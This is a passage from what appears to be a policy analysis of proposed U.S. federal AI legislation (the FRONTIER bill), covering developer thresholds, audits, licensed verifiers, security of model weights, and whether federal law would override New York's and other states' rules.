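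The bill would also give the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, including the part on weights, and the Under Secretary would have to review them every year. The Under Secretary could probably use these requirements to make developers name the attackers they intend to stop. It is less certain that a minimum for a *framework* could include a particular control, such as a limit on outgoing data, and developers would probably challenge such a requirement in court.

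The duties depend on a developer's size over the previous three years:

- A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies.
- A very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed private verifier.

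Counting spending as well as revenue covers well-funded laboratories that sell little, most of which fall below the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold. But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, including the one for computing power. If better methods let a small company train a dangerous model with less computation, officials could not lower the computing threshold to cover it.

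The yearly audit would test only compliance, as in Illinois. The licensed verifiers would also judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. They would see unredacted records and report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problem, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the fix was good enough. This is much better than a yearly signature, because a weakness in the protection of weights can't safely wait up to a year.

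However, the bill's test of adequacy is too lenient, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $100 billion of benefits a year, and poor security creates a 1% chance of a theft that does $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the model passes easily, even if a $50 million control would have removed most of the risk. A better test would be whether the developer had left out any precaution worth its cost.

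The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could require specified security measures. A first order could last 45 days, and violating it could cost $10 million a day. Storage isn't among the activities the Secretary could restrict, although the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes it. The Secretary could therefore stop a developer from running a model, but might not be able to make the developer delete a badly guarded copy that nobody was using.

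Whenever a developer redacted its framework, it would have to send the complete version to the Under Secretary. That would make the Commerce Department an obvious target for spies, so officials would do better to read the most sensitive parts at the developer's offices.

**Effect on state law.** The bill would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. Those areas cover nearly all of New York's, California's and Illinois's laws. The word "new" might protect existing obligations, but the bill also bars states from enforcing laws in these areas, and its sponsors want to replace the state rules with national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

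Security controls are not on the list. Read literally, the bill would let New York order a developer to limit outgoing data, but not require it to report whether it had done so or to let an outsider check. State attorneys general who signed up to receive reports could still sue under the federal law, so New York's Attorney General would keep a useful role, but DIGIT would have little left to do.

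### Will Congress override the states?

The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER bill to two committees on 23 July 2026 and seems to have taken no action on it since. The bill's three Republican and three Democratic sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it, because it will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Other AI bills have advanced only slightly further. Eleven had cleared committee by September but had not reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

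Congress has twice refused to override state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. House Republicans then failed to add a ban to the annual defence bill, as Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* recounts.

President Trump tried another way in December 2025, with an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order doesn't cancel any state law by itself, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out, so developers still have to obey New York's. Dozens of House Democrats have introduced a bill to repeal the order, according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026).

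In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace state rules with national ones, but without creating a new federal agency to write them, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported. A law that removed the state rules without replacing them would leave weights less protected than they are now. The draft Great American AI Act, which appeared in June, would have barred states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models", but it would also have made large developers address catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The FRONTIER bill grew out of that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), but its limits on the states have no end date.

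The next Congress may be more active. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in September. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that newly elected members want stronger AI regulation but that any bill must survive a presidential veto. A light federal law is therefore more likely than a strict one, and New York can't count on federal help soon.

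### State, federal or private?

The table compares New York, a federal agency and licensed private verifiers on four points.

| | New York | Federal agency | Licensed verifiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | Long practice in enforcing security rules, but few AI specialists | Intelligence agencies know the attackers; the Commerce Department would have to build a new office | Can pay market salaries, but few qualified firms exist |
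| Secrecy | Can't routinely receive classified warnings | Can handle classified material, but would hold many developers' secrets in one place | Can work on site, though each verifier adds people who know the defences |
| Speed | Has an office now, but its last big amendment took three years | Needs a new law first, then months or years of rulemaking | Could change their tests without new rules |
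| Independence | Has little stake in any developer's success | Buys AI models and wants American developers to stay ahead of China | Developers choose and pay them |

The best argument for state rules is that California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law while Congress argued. Illinois also added an audit requirement, which the FRONTIER bill copies almost word for word. Critics, including the Center for Data Innovation in *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026), reply that every additional state law adds friction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), however, argues that New York's law harmonises with California's.

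Carnegie is mostly right about weights so far, because the states have copied one another's clause on securing them. The objection would become stronger if New York required specific controls. A developer can't easily build one network for New York and another for everywhere else, so the strictest state would in effect set the rules for the whole country. A White House official told Spangler that the "most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". That is a reasonable complaint about democracy, but it is a weak argument against strict security rules, because a theft from a poorly protected developer would harm people in every state.

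The federal government has the strongest claim to expertise, because only it can compare what a developer sees on its network with what American spies learn abroad. Frazier, testifying to a House committee in 2025, also tied the regulation of frontier models to national security, which is a federal responsibility. But federal rulemaking can be very slow. CISA was still finishing its incident-reporting rule more than a year after the legal deadline. The government also wants to stay ahead of China, which gives it a reason to guard the weights but also a reason not to delay a launch over a security problem.

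Private verifiers can adapt fastest. If a new attack appears in March, a verifier can test for it in April, while an agency might take a year to change its rules. Their weakness is a lack of independence, and Rice and Weber's study of accounting suggests that auditors often approve weak controls. The FRONTIER bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry and letting the government revoke their licences. It would also protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may be necessary to attract any firms to the work but would give them less reason to be careful.

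It would help more if the regulator chose each developer's verifier and paid it from a fund to which all the developers contribute, so that no verifier would lose business by writing a critical report. New York's legislature could set this up without waiting for Congress. DIGIT would need only enough engineers to pick good verifiers and understand their findings, which is far more realistic for a small office than inspecting every developer itself.
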